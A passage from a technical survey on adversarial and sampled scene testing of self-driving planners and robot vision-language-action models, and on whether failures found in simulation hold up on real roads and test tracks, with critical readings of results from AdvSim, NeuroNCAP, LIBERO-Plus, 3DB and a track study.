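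Each evaluation of J requires simulating a full episode. Gradients are also harder to compute, because they would have to pass through the renderer, the policy and the motion model at every step. Most of the searches below are therefore black-box and run at most a few hundred episodes.

VerifAI and similar tools search closed-loop simulations to minimise ρ, but mostly in hand-built worlds. Several groups have instead rebuilt scenes from sensor recordings of real drives.

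### Moving the other vehicles

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) searched over the paths of nearby vehicles in *AdvSim*. They worked with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points. Starting from a recorded scene, the search changes a vehicle's acceleration and steering at each time step, and may also slightly shift its starting position, direction and speed. A simple model of how a car moves turns these values into a path, so the vehicle can't slide sideways or stop instantly. The simulator then deletes the vehicle's points from the recorded scan, fills the gap with background, draws the vehicle in its new place and removes whatever it now hides.

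To keep the test fair, the altered vehicle also may not hit anyone else or cross the human driver's path at the moment the driver was there. The human's path therefore remains safe in every scene, which rules out the unavoidable crashes that complicate some falsification results.

With one altered vehicle per scene, four driving systems had these collision rates over five seconds:

| Driving system | Recorded scenes | After the search |
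|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, straight from scan to path | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

In three of the four crashes that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the car hit a person or vehicle other than the one whose behaviour the search had changed. In one, P3 hit a crossing pedestrian after the search had changed how a nearby bus behaved. A test that tells the planner exactly where everyone is would miss failures caused by a hidden pedestrian.

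In these open-loop tests, however, each system received one second of data, produced one five-second plan and had to follow it to the end, which probably inflates all the collision rates. A car that crashed in 8.5% of five-second stretches would crash about once a minute. The researchers had picked the most interactive stretch of each recording, but much of that rate presumably comes from the car being unable to revise its plan. The increase in the collision rate is more informative than the rate itself, though a car that could revise its plan might avoid some of the added crashes too.

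The search also missed failures. Altering two vehicles raised P3's collision rate slightly, to 33.5%, but altering five lowered it to 26.9%. The search could have left the extra vehicles almost unchanged, so the lower rate must mean that it missed collisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible combinations of paths are harder to find with more vehicles. In a comparison of methods on P3, Bayesian optimisation reached a collision rate of 28.5% with 75 tries per scene, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600.

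Scenes found against one system only partly transferred to others. The other three systems had collision rates of 22% to 26% on scenes found against P3, above their rates on the recorded scenes. But PLT and P3 crashed slightly less often on scenes found against the imitation network than on the recorded scenes.

### Changing the shape of a vehicle

Sarva and colleagues (2023), in *Adv3D*, put the driving system in a closed loop and left everyone's path alone. They searched over the shape of the vehicle ahead. (Another attack from the same year, also called Adv3D, represents its adversarial objects as NeRFs and targets 3D object detectors.)

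To keep the shapes realistic, they computed the main ways in which a large set of computer models of cars, vans and pick-up trucks differ from one another. Any shape is then

average shape + W z,

where the columns of W are those typical differences and z is a short list of weights. Each weight has to stay within the range found in the real models. The search can thus produce a short, wide truck, but not a car covered in spikes. When the researchers instead moved the corners of a mesh directly in one test scene, they had to allow shifts of up to a metre to do similar damage, and the results no longer looked like vehicles.

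They used 100 recordings of motorway driving and allowed the search 100 episodes per recording. For comparison, they optimised shapes while the car followed its recorded path, then tested those shapes with the car driving itself.

| Shape of the vehicle ahead | Detection precision | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 0.194 | 0.331 |
| Optimised in open loop | 88.3% | 0.207 | 0.337 |
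| Optimised in closed loop | 80.1% | 0.265 | 0.401 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness. The shapes from the open-loop search had almost no effect once the car drove itself. A failure that depends on an exact sequence of viewpoints disappears when the car takes a slightly different path, much as Liu's dented meshes stopped working from other camera positions.

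Sarva and colleagues report no collision rate. The worst average sideways acceleration is under 3% of gravity, so the averages indicate a rougher ride and poorer detection rather than danger, though a few hard stops may not show up in them. The perception errors that are easiest to produce are evidently not the ones that affect driving most. In a smaller test on ten recordings, a search that aimed only to worsen detection lowered precision by about 19 points but hardly changed how the car drove. A search that targeted the plan lowered precision by only two points but raised jerk by almost half.

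It is also unclear how much the invented shapes added. In one scene, the researchers tried all 746 vehicles in their library, and the worst lowered detection precision from 98.7% to 52.7%. The optimised shape did only slightly more harm, lowering it to 50.3%. The main benefit of searching was that it took 20 GPU-hours, compared with 147 for trying every vehicle.

Even 20 hours is a long time for one scene. Each closed-loop episode took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 3 seconds for each of AdvSim's open-loop tries. The set-ups differ in other ways, but part of the gap comes from running the simulation in a closed loop. A simulator can compute the background once and reuse it if the car's path is fixed, but it has to compute every scan afresh if the car chooses its own path.

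### Crash tests in reconstructed streets

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tested planners that use cameras. It fitted NeRFs to 14 recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of urban drives, and placed another vehicle on a collision course. The other vehicle stands still in the lane, comes head-on or crosses from the side, and a collision follows after about four seconds unless the tested car acts to avoid it. The design follows Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars.

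NeuroNCAP has no optimiser. The researchers designed each scenario by hand and ran it 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. They kept the images plausible by using only vehicles that the original cameras had captured up close and from suitable angles. Their renderer can't handle bodies that bend, so the scenarios include no pedestrians, and it can't render rain accurately.

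A run without a collision scores 5 points. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r),

where v_i is the speed of impact and v_r is what it would have been if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

The two planners, UniAD and VAD, are end-to-end networks that turn camera images into a path. An optional correction step then pushes the path away from objects the network has detected. UniAD normally includes this step and VAD doesn't. The table gives collision rates.

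| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

The last row shows a simple rule that drives straight and brakes if UniAD's detector reports something in the way less than two seconds ahead. It avoided nine out of ten stationary vehicles, while UniAD's uncorrected plan hit almost nine out of ten. The network had detected the obstacle and planned a path through it anyway. The rule's 100% collision rate in head-on scenes means little, because braking can't prevent those collisions and the car has to steer.

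Open-loop scores had not revealed these failures. Both planners stay close to the human driver's path on ordinary nuScenes recordings, but nothing in those recordings requires an emergency stop. With failure rates near 90%, a tester also doesn't need a search to find failures, because almost any scene produces one.

Later planners do better. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that its driving model, built on video prediction, scored 2.38 out of 5 in head-on scenes, where corrected VAD had scored 1.44. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) measured collision rates of 28.0% for the planner SparseDrive and 37.5% for another planner, DiffusionDrive.

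They also sorted DiffusionDrive's collisions by cause and found that it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of them. This agrees with the result of the braking rule, but the threshold for detection was low. A vehicle counted as detected if the network found it at least half the time between 5 and 35 m. Complete failure to detect the vehicle was therefore rarely the cause, but some collisions classed as planning failures could have resulted from late or intermittent detection.

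### Searching without rendering

Once a planner handles most hand-made scenes, it becomes worthwhile to search for scenes where it still fails. Seyam and colleagues render their scenes with MagicDriveV2, a video generator that produces the views from six cameras, given the position and path of every vehicle. Generating a 5.4-second clip takes 1.4 GPU-hours, so a search for 50 scenes, at about 60 tries per scene, would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours even without computing gradients.

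They avoid this by taking the video out of the search:

1. Copy the part of the planner that chooses a path, and freeze it.
2. Train a small network that feeds this part from a list of true positions, as if the planner had seen them.
3. Follow gradients through the copy to adjust another vehicle's steering and acceleration until it meets the car.
4. Sort the attacks by direction of approach and timing, and keep the closest one of each kind, so that the search doesn't keep rediscovering a single failure.
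5. Look for a path by which the car could have escaped after a one-second delay, and discard the scene if there is none.
6. Render the attacks that remain.

The search takes about 30 GPU-hours per planner. The fifth step discarded 15% of the attacks, which roughly indicates how many unavoidable crashes an unfiltered search would report as failures.

The copied planner works from perfect positions, so the search can't find failures of vision, such as a white van disappearing against a bright sky or a car seen at an odd angle looking like part of a building. Seyam and colleagues justify the method with their finding that detection is rarely the problem, at least in NeuroNCAP's scenes, which contain only vehicles in clear weather. The method would be poorly suited to a planner whose weakness was perception.

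### Learned world models as test generators

A NeRF can only redraw a recorded street, and its images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the car's actions. It has learned from many drives how traffic and scenery change, so it can in principle continue a scene in a direction that no car took. This is attractive because dangerous moments are rare, making up less than 0.03% of driving time according to an estimate that Seyam and colleagues cite.

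Car makers have begun to use such models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), written by the model's developers, describes a world model that builds closed-loop scenes from recordings, both to train a driving policy and to test it on 1,000 selected cases. It reports that the trained policy slows down earlier as situations change and is safer than a leading alternative. The test scenes start from separate recordings, but the same kind of world model appears to generate them. A policy trained in a world model can learn the model's peculiarities, such as other drivers who always give way, and a test in the same model would reward the policy for relying on them.

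*CounterScene* (2026) also uses generative world models for closed-loop safety tests, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) generates photorealistic critical scenes to adapt driving systems.

World models make it harder to know what is true in a scene. With an inserted NeRF vehicle, the simulator stores the vehicle's exact position and can calculate whether the cars touched. Pure video has no such record, so if a van fades out between two frames, nobody can say whether the car should have braked for it. Generators like MagicDriveV2 partly solve this by taking a layout as input, which serves as the ground truth as long as the video matches it.

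Using generated video also doesn't necessarily make a test closed-loop. Challenger, a benchmark of generated cut-ins and sudden lane changes, replays fixed videos and compares each planner's output with what happens next. Seyam and colleagues report collision rates on Challenger up to 26 times those on ordinary nuScenes recordings, but these are open-loop rates, like AdvSim's.

### A search over what a robot arm sees

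A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs small movements of a robot's hand. Researchers often test VLAs in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. One group varies the spatial arrangement, one the objects and one the goal, and the fourth, called Long, contains tasks with many steps.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched over three kinds of change in LIBERO, one at a time:

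- the orientation of an important object, with three angles and no limit on any of them
- a single lamp, with a position, a radius and a brightness, described by the same soft-edged formula as in the group's earlier work on relighting photographs
- the position on the table of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode

A search that learns only whether each episode succeeded has little to follow. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the robot's movements A_i at each step with those it makes in the unaltered scene, and maximise

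−Σ_i cos(A_i^clean, A_i^altered) + λ · [1 if the task fails].

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. A robot that reaches the cup by another route also scores as different, so the second term adds a large bonus for actual failure. Over N steps the first term lies between −N and N, so λ must exceed 2N to guarantee that every failure outranks every success.

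CMA-ES, which Madan and colleagues used for moving cameras, adjusts the numbers. It tries ten settings in each of 50 rounds, or 500 in all. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Unaltered | Rotated object: random / searched | Lamp: random / searched | Picture on table: random / searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
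| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

Long tasks were the hardest. OpenVLA failed at least 89% of them under every kind of change the search covered, though it also failed 46% with no change.

The rotation results are the highest and the most doubtful. Liu and colleagues allowed every orientation to include accidents such as a knocked-over cup, but they describe no check that the arm could still do the task. A gripper that can lift a bowl by its rim may have nothing to hold when the bowl is upside down, and then even a robot with perfect vision would fail. A tester could find out whether the tasks were possible by having a person steer the simulated arm through a sample of the failures.

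The picture on the table is better evidence because it doesn't touch or hide anything. Moving it to the worst place raised π0.5's failure rate from 4% to 46%, while moving it to a random place raised the rate only to 12%.

π0.5 failed 5% of the time under random lamps and 12% under lamps chosen by a search with 500 tries. The random sample alone can't distinguish a few settings that always cause failure from a small risk of failure everywhere. If one lamp setting in twenty reliably made the robot fail, the search would almost certainly have found it, and the searched failure rate would have approached 100%. So either the search was poor, or no lamp within the permitted range reliably defeats π0.5 and most of the failures under random lamps would have happened anyway.

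### A larger sample with no search

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the same simulated tasks in seven ways but drew the changes without looking for bad ones. Three of the seven are close to the scene parameters in this section:

- Camera: up to twice the usual distance, moved 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2° to 10° on the spot.
- Light: changes in colour, direction and the strength of highlights, with shadows on or off.
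- Layout: extra objects drawn from a set of 416, or a new position and orientation for the target.

The table gives success rates, not failure rates, for six of the ten models.

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Light | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
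| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

Three models' success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the outside camera moved. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is hard to accept when the camera may swing 75° around the table. But Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), who developed *AnyCamVLA* to make policies less sensitive to camera position, found that even a 3 cm shift of the wrist camera can halve the success rate.

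A camera on the robot's wrist explains much of the difference between models. Removing it from OpenVLA-OFT cut the success rate under camera changes from 59.7% to 16.8%. The wrist camera also helps with lighting changes. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks using only the wrist view.

Several models still succeeded with extra objects on the table but failed when the target had moved. They also tended to continue the old task when the instruction named a different object. Fei and colleagues conclude that these policies have partly memorised where to reach. Such a policy repeats a movement instead of correcting it, so it makes no use of the closed loop.

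### What the search adds

For three models, the two studies can be compared on lighting. The table gives failure rates.

| Model | Sampled by Fei and colleagues | Sampled by Liu and colleagues | Searched by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95.6% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.2% | 26% | 48% |
| UniVLA | 40.9% | 12.5% | 34.5% |

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, the choice of which lights to allow mattered more than the search. Plain sampling from one range of lights produced more failures than a 500-try search of another. One of the two studies moves a single soft lamp, and the other changes the colour and direction of the main light and switches off shadows.

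Within a single range, searching raised the failure rate in every case, by 7 to 51 percentage points. But as with ViewFool, comparing a random average with a chosen setting understates random search. If π0.5's 35% failure rate under random rotation came entirely from orientations in which it always fails, ten random tries would find one 99% of the time. The best evidence that the search found something more specific comes from π0.5 on the spatial tasks. The model failed 98% of the time within the region the search found. When Liu and colleagues made that region ten times as wide, it failed 18% of the time, the same as for random orientations.

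Sampling is better for comparing kinds of change and for producing an average that other researchers can reproduce. It shows that camera position is a bigger problem than light for nearly every model, which a search over one kind of change can't show. The success rates above include tasks that most models could solve. Fei and colleagues left those out of the published benchmark of 10,030 tasks, so a score on it isn't an average over all the changes they generated.

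Neither study searched combinations of changes, where a search might add most. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of changes. If two changes lowered success independently, their success rates relative to the unaltered tasks would multiply, as they roughly did for Abbas and Deny's turned and shrunken objects. For a camera change and a light change together, that predicts 59.7% × 85.8% / 97.1%, or 53%. The measured rates for pairs were consistently below these predictions.

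Nearly all of these robot results come from one simulator. Liu and colleagues also tried their changes on a real arm with three tasks and show failures of each kind, but give no failure rates. The models all learned LIBERO's tasks from demonstrations in LIBERO, typically filmed from fixed camera positions, so some of the fragility may come from that narrow training rather than from VLAs in general.

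## Whether failures found in simulation occur in the real world

A failure found in simulation can be a false alarm, meaning it doesn't happen when someone sets up the same scene physically. Testing in simulation can also miss a failure because its cause, such as dirt on the lens or low sun on a wet road, isn't simulated. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the matching physical situation.

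To find false alarms, testers physically rebuild scenes that failed in simulation, as Dong and colleagues did when they filmed real objects from the viewpoints ViewFool had found. To find hidden failures, testers must start from scenes that the system passed in simulation or from known real-world failures. Alcorn and colleagues started from known failures, posing 3D models to match misclassified photographs. Nearly half of the failures on ordinary-looking photographs didn't appear in the renders.

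### Why searches turn up false alarms

Call a model's loss in a physical scene L_real(φ) and its loss in the simulated version L_sim(φ). Then

L_sim(φ) = L_real(φ) + e(φ),

where e is the simulator's error. Over scenes drawn at random, e may average zero. An optimiser, however, picks the scenes with the highest L_sim, and some of those scores are high mainly because e is large. The average error over the chosen scenes is therefore above zero, even if the simulator has no overall bias.

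The size of the effect depends on how much e varies. Suppose L_real and e vary independently along bell curves, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_e. For a scene whose simulated loss is s above average, the expected error is

s σ_e² / (σ_r² + σ_e²).

With σ_r = 2, σ_e = 1 and s = 10, the expected error is 2, so the scene is still much harder than average in reality. Real simulators probably behave worse. Their errors may be tiny in most scenes and huge in a few, such as when a reconstructed surface tears at one camera angle. A longer search is more likely to find one of these large errors.

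Random sampling avoids this selection effect, but most of the failures it finds can still be false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in one physical scene in 1,000, and the simulator's result matches the real one 99% of the time. In 10,000 random scenes, the simulator would report about 10 real failures and 100 false ones, so only about one in eleven reported failures would be real.

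A simulator can also miss real failures, and more searching won't find them if it can't reproduce the conditions that cause them. If it can't render rain, for example, no number of runs will show how the car drives in rain.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a room

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, rebuilt simulated scenes by hand to see whether a classifier made the same mistakes. 3DB is a software framework for testing vision models, and a test takes five steps:

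1. Collect 3D models of objects and the surroundings to put them in.
2. Choose what may vary, such as pose, zoom, background or surface texture.
3. Choose a search policy, which decides which combinations to render.
4. Load the vision model and run it on the renders.
5. Look through the results for each object and each setting on a dashboard.

The software from Leclerc and colleagues lets users supply an adversarial search policy or swap in a differentiable renderer. In their own experiments, the researchers mostly sampled at random or on a grid, because they wanted to measure average accuracy under each condition. They used Blender, which is not differentiable, and tested a ResNet-18 that labels 69.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

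One of their case studies, which took one researcher less than a day, began with a map of how accuracy depended on which part of an object was visible. The classifier was less accurate on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. They added a setting that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, then rendered each mixture from viewpoints that show the inside. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

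The case shows how quickly a tester can check a hunch in simulation, but the finding is less certain. The classifier recognised the 3D mug in only 13.4% of simple renders on a white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs. Many of the changes in its predictions may therefore have been from one wrong label to another. The physical test also didn't include the liquids.

For that test, the researchers built a 3D copy of a studio room, including its lighting, and obtained 3D models of objects they had on hand. They varied each object's pose and location in simulation. For each object, they picked five renders that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated all ten in the room. A phone app laid the render over the camera view to help them position the object. The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of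 cases.

Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. Ordinary 3D scanning tends to record reflections as part of the surface colour, so a highlight stays fixed to the surface when the object turns. The researchers corrected the materials by hand and think better tuning might raise the agreement, but acknowledge that this would need a larger study.

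#### What the equal split does to the 85%

Let p be the share of correct renders that were also correct as photographs, and q the share of wrong renders that were also wrong as photographs. With equal numbers of each, the agreement is

(p + q)/2 = 0.85.

Because of the equal split, a simulator unrelated to reality would score 50% on this test, however accurate the classifier was. A score of 85% is therefore more impressive than it would be on random scenes. If a classifier were right on 90% of random renders and 90% of the matching photographs, the two sets of results would agree 82% of the time even if they were unrelated.

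The split also means that we shouldn't expect 85% agreement on random scenes. If the classifier is right on 90% of renders, the overall agreement is 0.9p + 0.1q, where p is the agreement on renders it gets right and q is the agreement on renders it gets wrong. That could be anywhere from 73% (p = 0.7, q = 1) to 97% (p = 1, q = 0.7).

Simulation could miss many real failures even with 85% agreement. If p = q = 0.85 and the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 random scenes right in simulation, it would fail in reality on 135 of those 900 and on 85 of the other 100. The simulation would therefore reveal only 85 of the 220 real failures, or 39%. Some of the disagreement must come from imperfect alignment of the objects, so a simulator of this quality may do better.

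The false-alarm rate could be higher for an adversarial search, because the failures on rendered images in this test came from varying the scene over a range of realistic poses rather than searching for the highest loss.

### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison with a whole car. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then continues. They described it in Scenic, used VerifAI to sample it, and simulated it in a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system.

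Three numbers varied, each drawn uniformly from its range:

- the delay before the pedestrian starts walking, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance walked before hesitating, from 4 to 7 m
- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds

The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its sides are 0.95 m from it, so a violation in front of the car is nearly a collision, but a violation beside it may leave a gap of more than a metre.

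The researchers simulated 1,294 tests, and 2% of them broke the specification. They chose seven to repeat on the track. Two (F1 and F2) were unsafe in simulation, three (M1, M2 and M3) were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe tests, and two (S1 and S2) had only safe tests around them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of a real Lincoln sedan running Apollo. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half-day.

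| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

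The tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one collision with the dummy. The tests that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%).

With so few runs, both percentages are very uncertain. The exact 95% binomial interval is 24% to 91% for the unsafe tests and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume independent runs and the 23 runs repeat only seven tests.

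The simulation seems to provide some information about what happens on the track. If it provided none and the runs were independent, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among the eight F runs less than 1% of the time.

The study provides much less evidence about real failures that the simulation misses. About 26 of the simulated tests were unsafe, and if 62.5% of those are unsafe in reality, the simulation found about 16 real failures. The other 1,268 tests would contain as many real failures if only 1.3% of them were unsafe in reality, and fifteen track runs are too few to rule out a rate that low. The one unsafe run among the fifteen was a near miss at 1.94 m in M3, which had passed in simulation at a distance of 5.85 m. In S1, which was supposed to be robustly safe, the car once came within 2.79 m.

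In 17 of the 23 runs, the car stayed farther from the pedestrian than it had in simulation.

#### How far the paths differed

Some of the difference arose because the platform couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so someone triggered it by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track.

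The car's paths were compared using the Skorokhod metric and dynamic time warping. The Skorokhod metric gives the largest deviation between two timed paths, counting one metre of distance the same as one second of delay. Dynamic time warping gives an average deviation over the whole path.

| Measure | Track against simulation | Identical simulations against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Skorokhod metric | 5.05 to 10.88 | 1.11 to 3.67 |
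| Dynamic time warping | 0.90 to 1.39 | 0.17 to 0.37 |

The gap was largest in the run that ended in the collision. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers conclude that the simulator is good enough to suggest useful track tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

Repeated runs of the same simulation differ by a surprisingly large amount, a fifth to two-thirds of the gap between simulation and track on the Skorokhod metric. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator, and a better renderer wouldn't remove it. A test that passes once in simulation might fail on a second try, so repeating borderline tests would be an easy improvement.

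#### Causes of the unsafe runs

The researchers replayed the track recordings to find a likely cause for each of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first, and one to prediction, because Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car. They attributed the remaining run, the one with the collision, to perception, because Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

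Apollo detected obstacles with lidar in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about whether errors on rendered camera images also occur on real ones. The causes of the failures were also identified from the track recordings alone, so a simulated run and its track counterpart could have been unsafe for different reasons. In that case, fixing the simulated fault wouldn't fix the real one.

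### Checking a simulator for the job it has to do

For scene search, the model under test has to fail in the same scenes in simulation as in reality, but the simulator doesn't have to look realistic to people. Developers can check whether the failures match at several points between the sensor and the car's final path.

#### Comparing sensor readings

*VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for several kinds of robot sensor, compares simulated readings with real ones. One test simulated a thermal camera filming a mug as it filled with hot tea. Over the next four seconds, the simulated heating differed from a real recording by an average of 7.6% of the real mug's temperature range. Another test simulated a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance from the phase shift of reflected light. The average phase error on a stop sign was 0.13 radians, or about 2% of a full cycle. This test started from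 real video of the sign, so it checked the sensor model but not the rendering of the scene.

Such figures help locate faults in a simulator, but they don't show how much a given error matters to a detector. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examined this for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The study trained detectors on different mixtures of real data and data from the CARLA driving simulator. On two test sets of real recordings, accuracy rose steadily with the share of real data. The simulated events therefore seem to differ from real ones in ways that affect detection.

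#### Comparing the model's output on paired scenes

A more direct method runs the same model on real images and on renders of the same moments. *DecoupleGS* (2026), a driving simulator based on Gaussian splatting, does this with UniAD, a planner also used in NeuroNCAP's crash tests. The displacement error in the table is the average distance between the planned path and the reference path. A good simulator's renders should give the same error as the real images, not a lower one.

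| Input to UniAD | Displacement error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The planner UniAD did worse on images from all four simulators than on real images. Its displacement error was 8% higher with DecoupleGS and 51% higher with RealEngine, so a tester using these simulators would blame the planner for errors that the rendered images caused. The comparison comes from DecoupleGS's own paper and covers only open-loop planning. The paper's closed-loop tests have no real drives to compare with.

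A detector can also have the same average miss rate on real and rendered images but fail in different scenes. Suppose it misses the obstacle in 10 of 100 real images and in 10 of the 100 matching renders. Error consistency, which Ollikka and colleagues used to compare people with networks, measures how much the failures overlap. It would be 1 if the same ten scenes failed in both sets, 0.44 if five of them did, and −0.11 if none did. For a scene search, error consistency is more informative than the averages, because the tester needs to know whether the particular scenes that the search returns will fail in reality.

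*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) compares whole simulated drives with real ones. It reruns a car's own software in simulation on 50 recorded clips, in which the car follows another vehicle or another vehicle cuts in, and measures how far the new path drifts from the real one. Because errors in simulated traffic and vehicle motion also cause drift, a baseline run gives the software the perception results from the real drive instead of rendered images. The difference in drift between the two runs then reflects the images alone. The paper concludes that the rendered images are good enough to replace the recorded perception results.

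#### Comparing reasons

Even when a model gives the same output for a real image and its render, it may be relying on different features in each. For example, a steering network might follow the lane markings in real images and the kerb in renders. The steering angles would match until a search removed the kerb, and the resulting failure would not occur on a real road.

*C-DFF* (2026) tests whether failures found in simulation also occur in the real world by comparing how much a model relies on each type of scene content in a real image and in its synthetic copy. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) also compares three driving models across real and synthetic pairs. One chooses a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks the lane lines. The pairs come from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, which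 copies the path of KITTI's camera frame by frame.

All of these comparisons require closely aligned pairs. *C-DFF* warns that misalignment inflates the measured gap, and the same problem would have affected the photographs that Leclerc and colleagues aligned by hand.

#### When relative results are enough

A simulator with the wrong failure rates can still be useful if it ranks conditions correctly. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* (2025) compared eye-tracking models trained on real data with models trained on synthetic data, testing each on the type of data it was trained on. Their errors differed in size, but changes in those errors were highly correlated as the images became blurrier, darker or noisier. An engineer could therefore use the simulation to choose between two cameras without relying on its exact error figures.

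The track results of Fremont and colleagues support a similar use. Their simulator estimated the distance to the pedestrian poorly but did separate the more dangerous tests from the less dangerous ones. Neither result shows that the ranking holds in the extreme scenes an optimiser searches for, since developers mostly validate their simulators on ordinary scenes.

### What vehicle approval requires

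European and international rules now let manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence that an automated vehicle is safe, provided they show that the simulation is credible. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves.

The regulation requires manufacturers to document the whole set of simulation tools, including its assumptions and known limits. Several of the requirements bear directly on false alarms and hidden failures:

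- The manufacturer has to justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test.
- It has to compare simulation with reality using suitable measures, which may include detection rates, positions over time, time to collision and the moment of braking.
- It has to search the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.
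- It has to estimate the uncertainty of the results and, where necessary, add a safety margin.
- If the simulation contains random elements, it has to measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly.

The approval authority assesses this documentation and may run its own physical tests. The outcome also defines the conditions under which the manufacturer may rely on the simulation.

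The section on simulation sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the required level of agreement, and shows that the simulation reaches it. A manufacturer could presumably choose average detection rate as a measure, which doesn't show whether the same scenes fail in simulation and in the real world.

The safety margin could also make the simulated tests much harder to pass. In M3, the real car came 3.9 m closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one. To cover an error of that size, a minimum distance of 2.5 m on the road would have to become 6.4 m in simulation, and none of the seven simulated tests would meet it.

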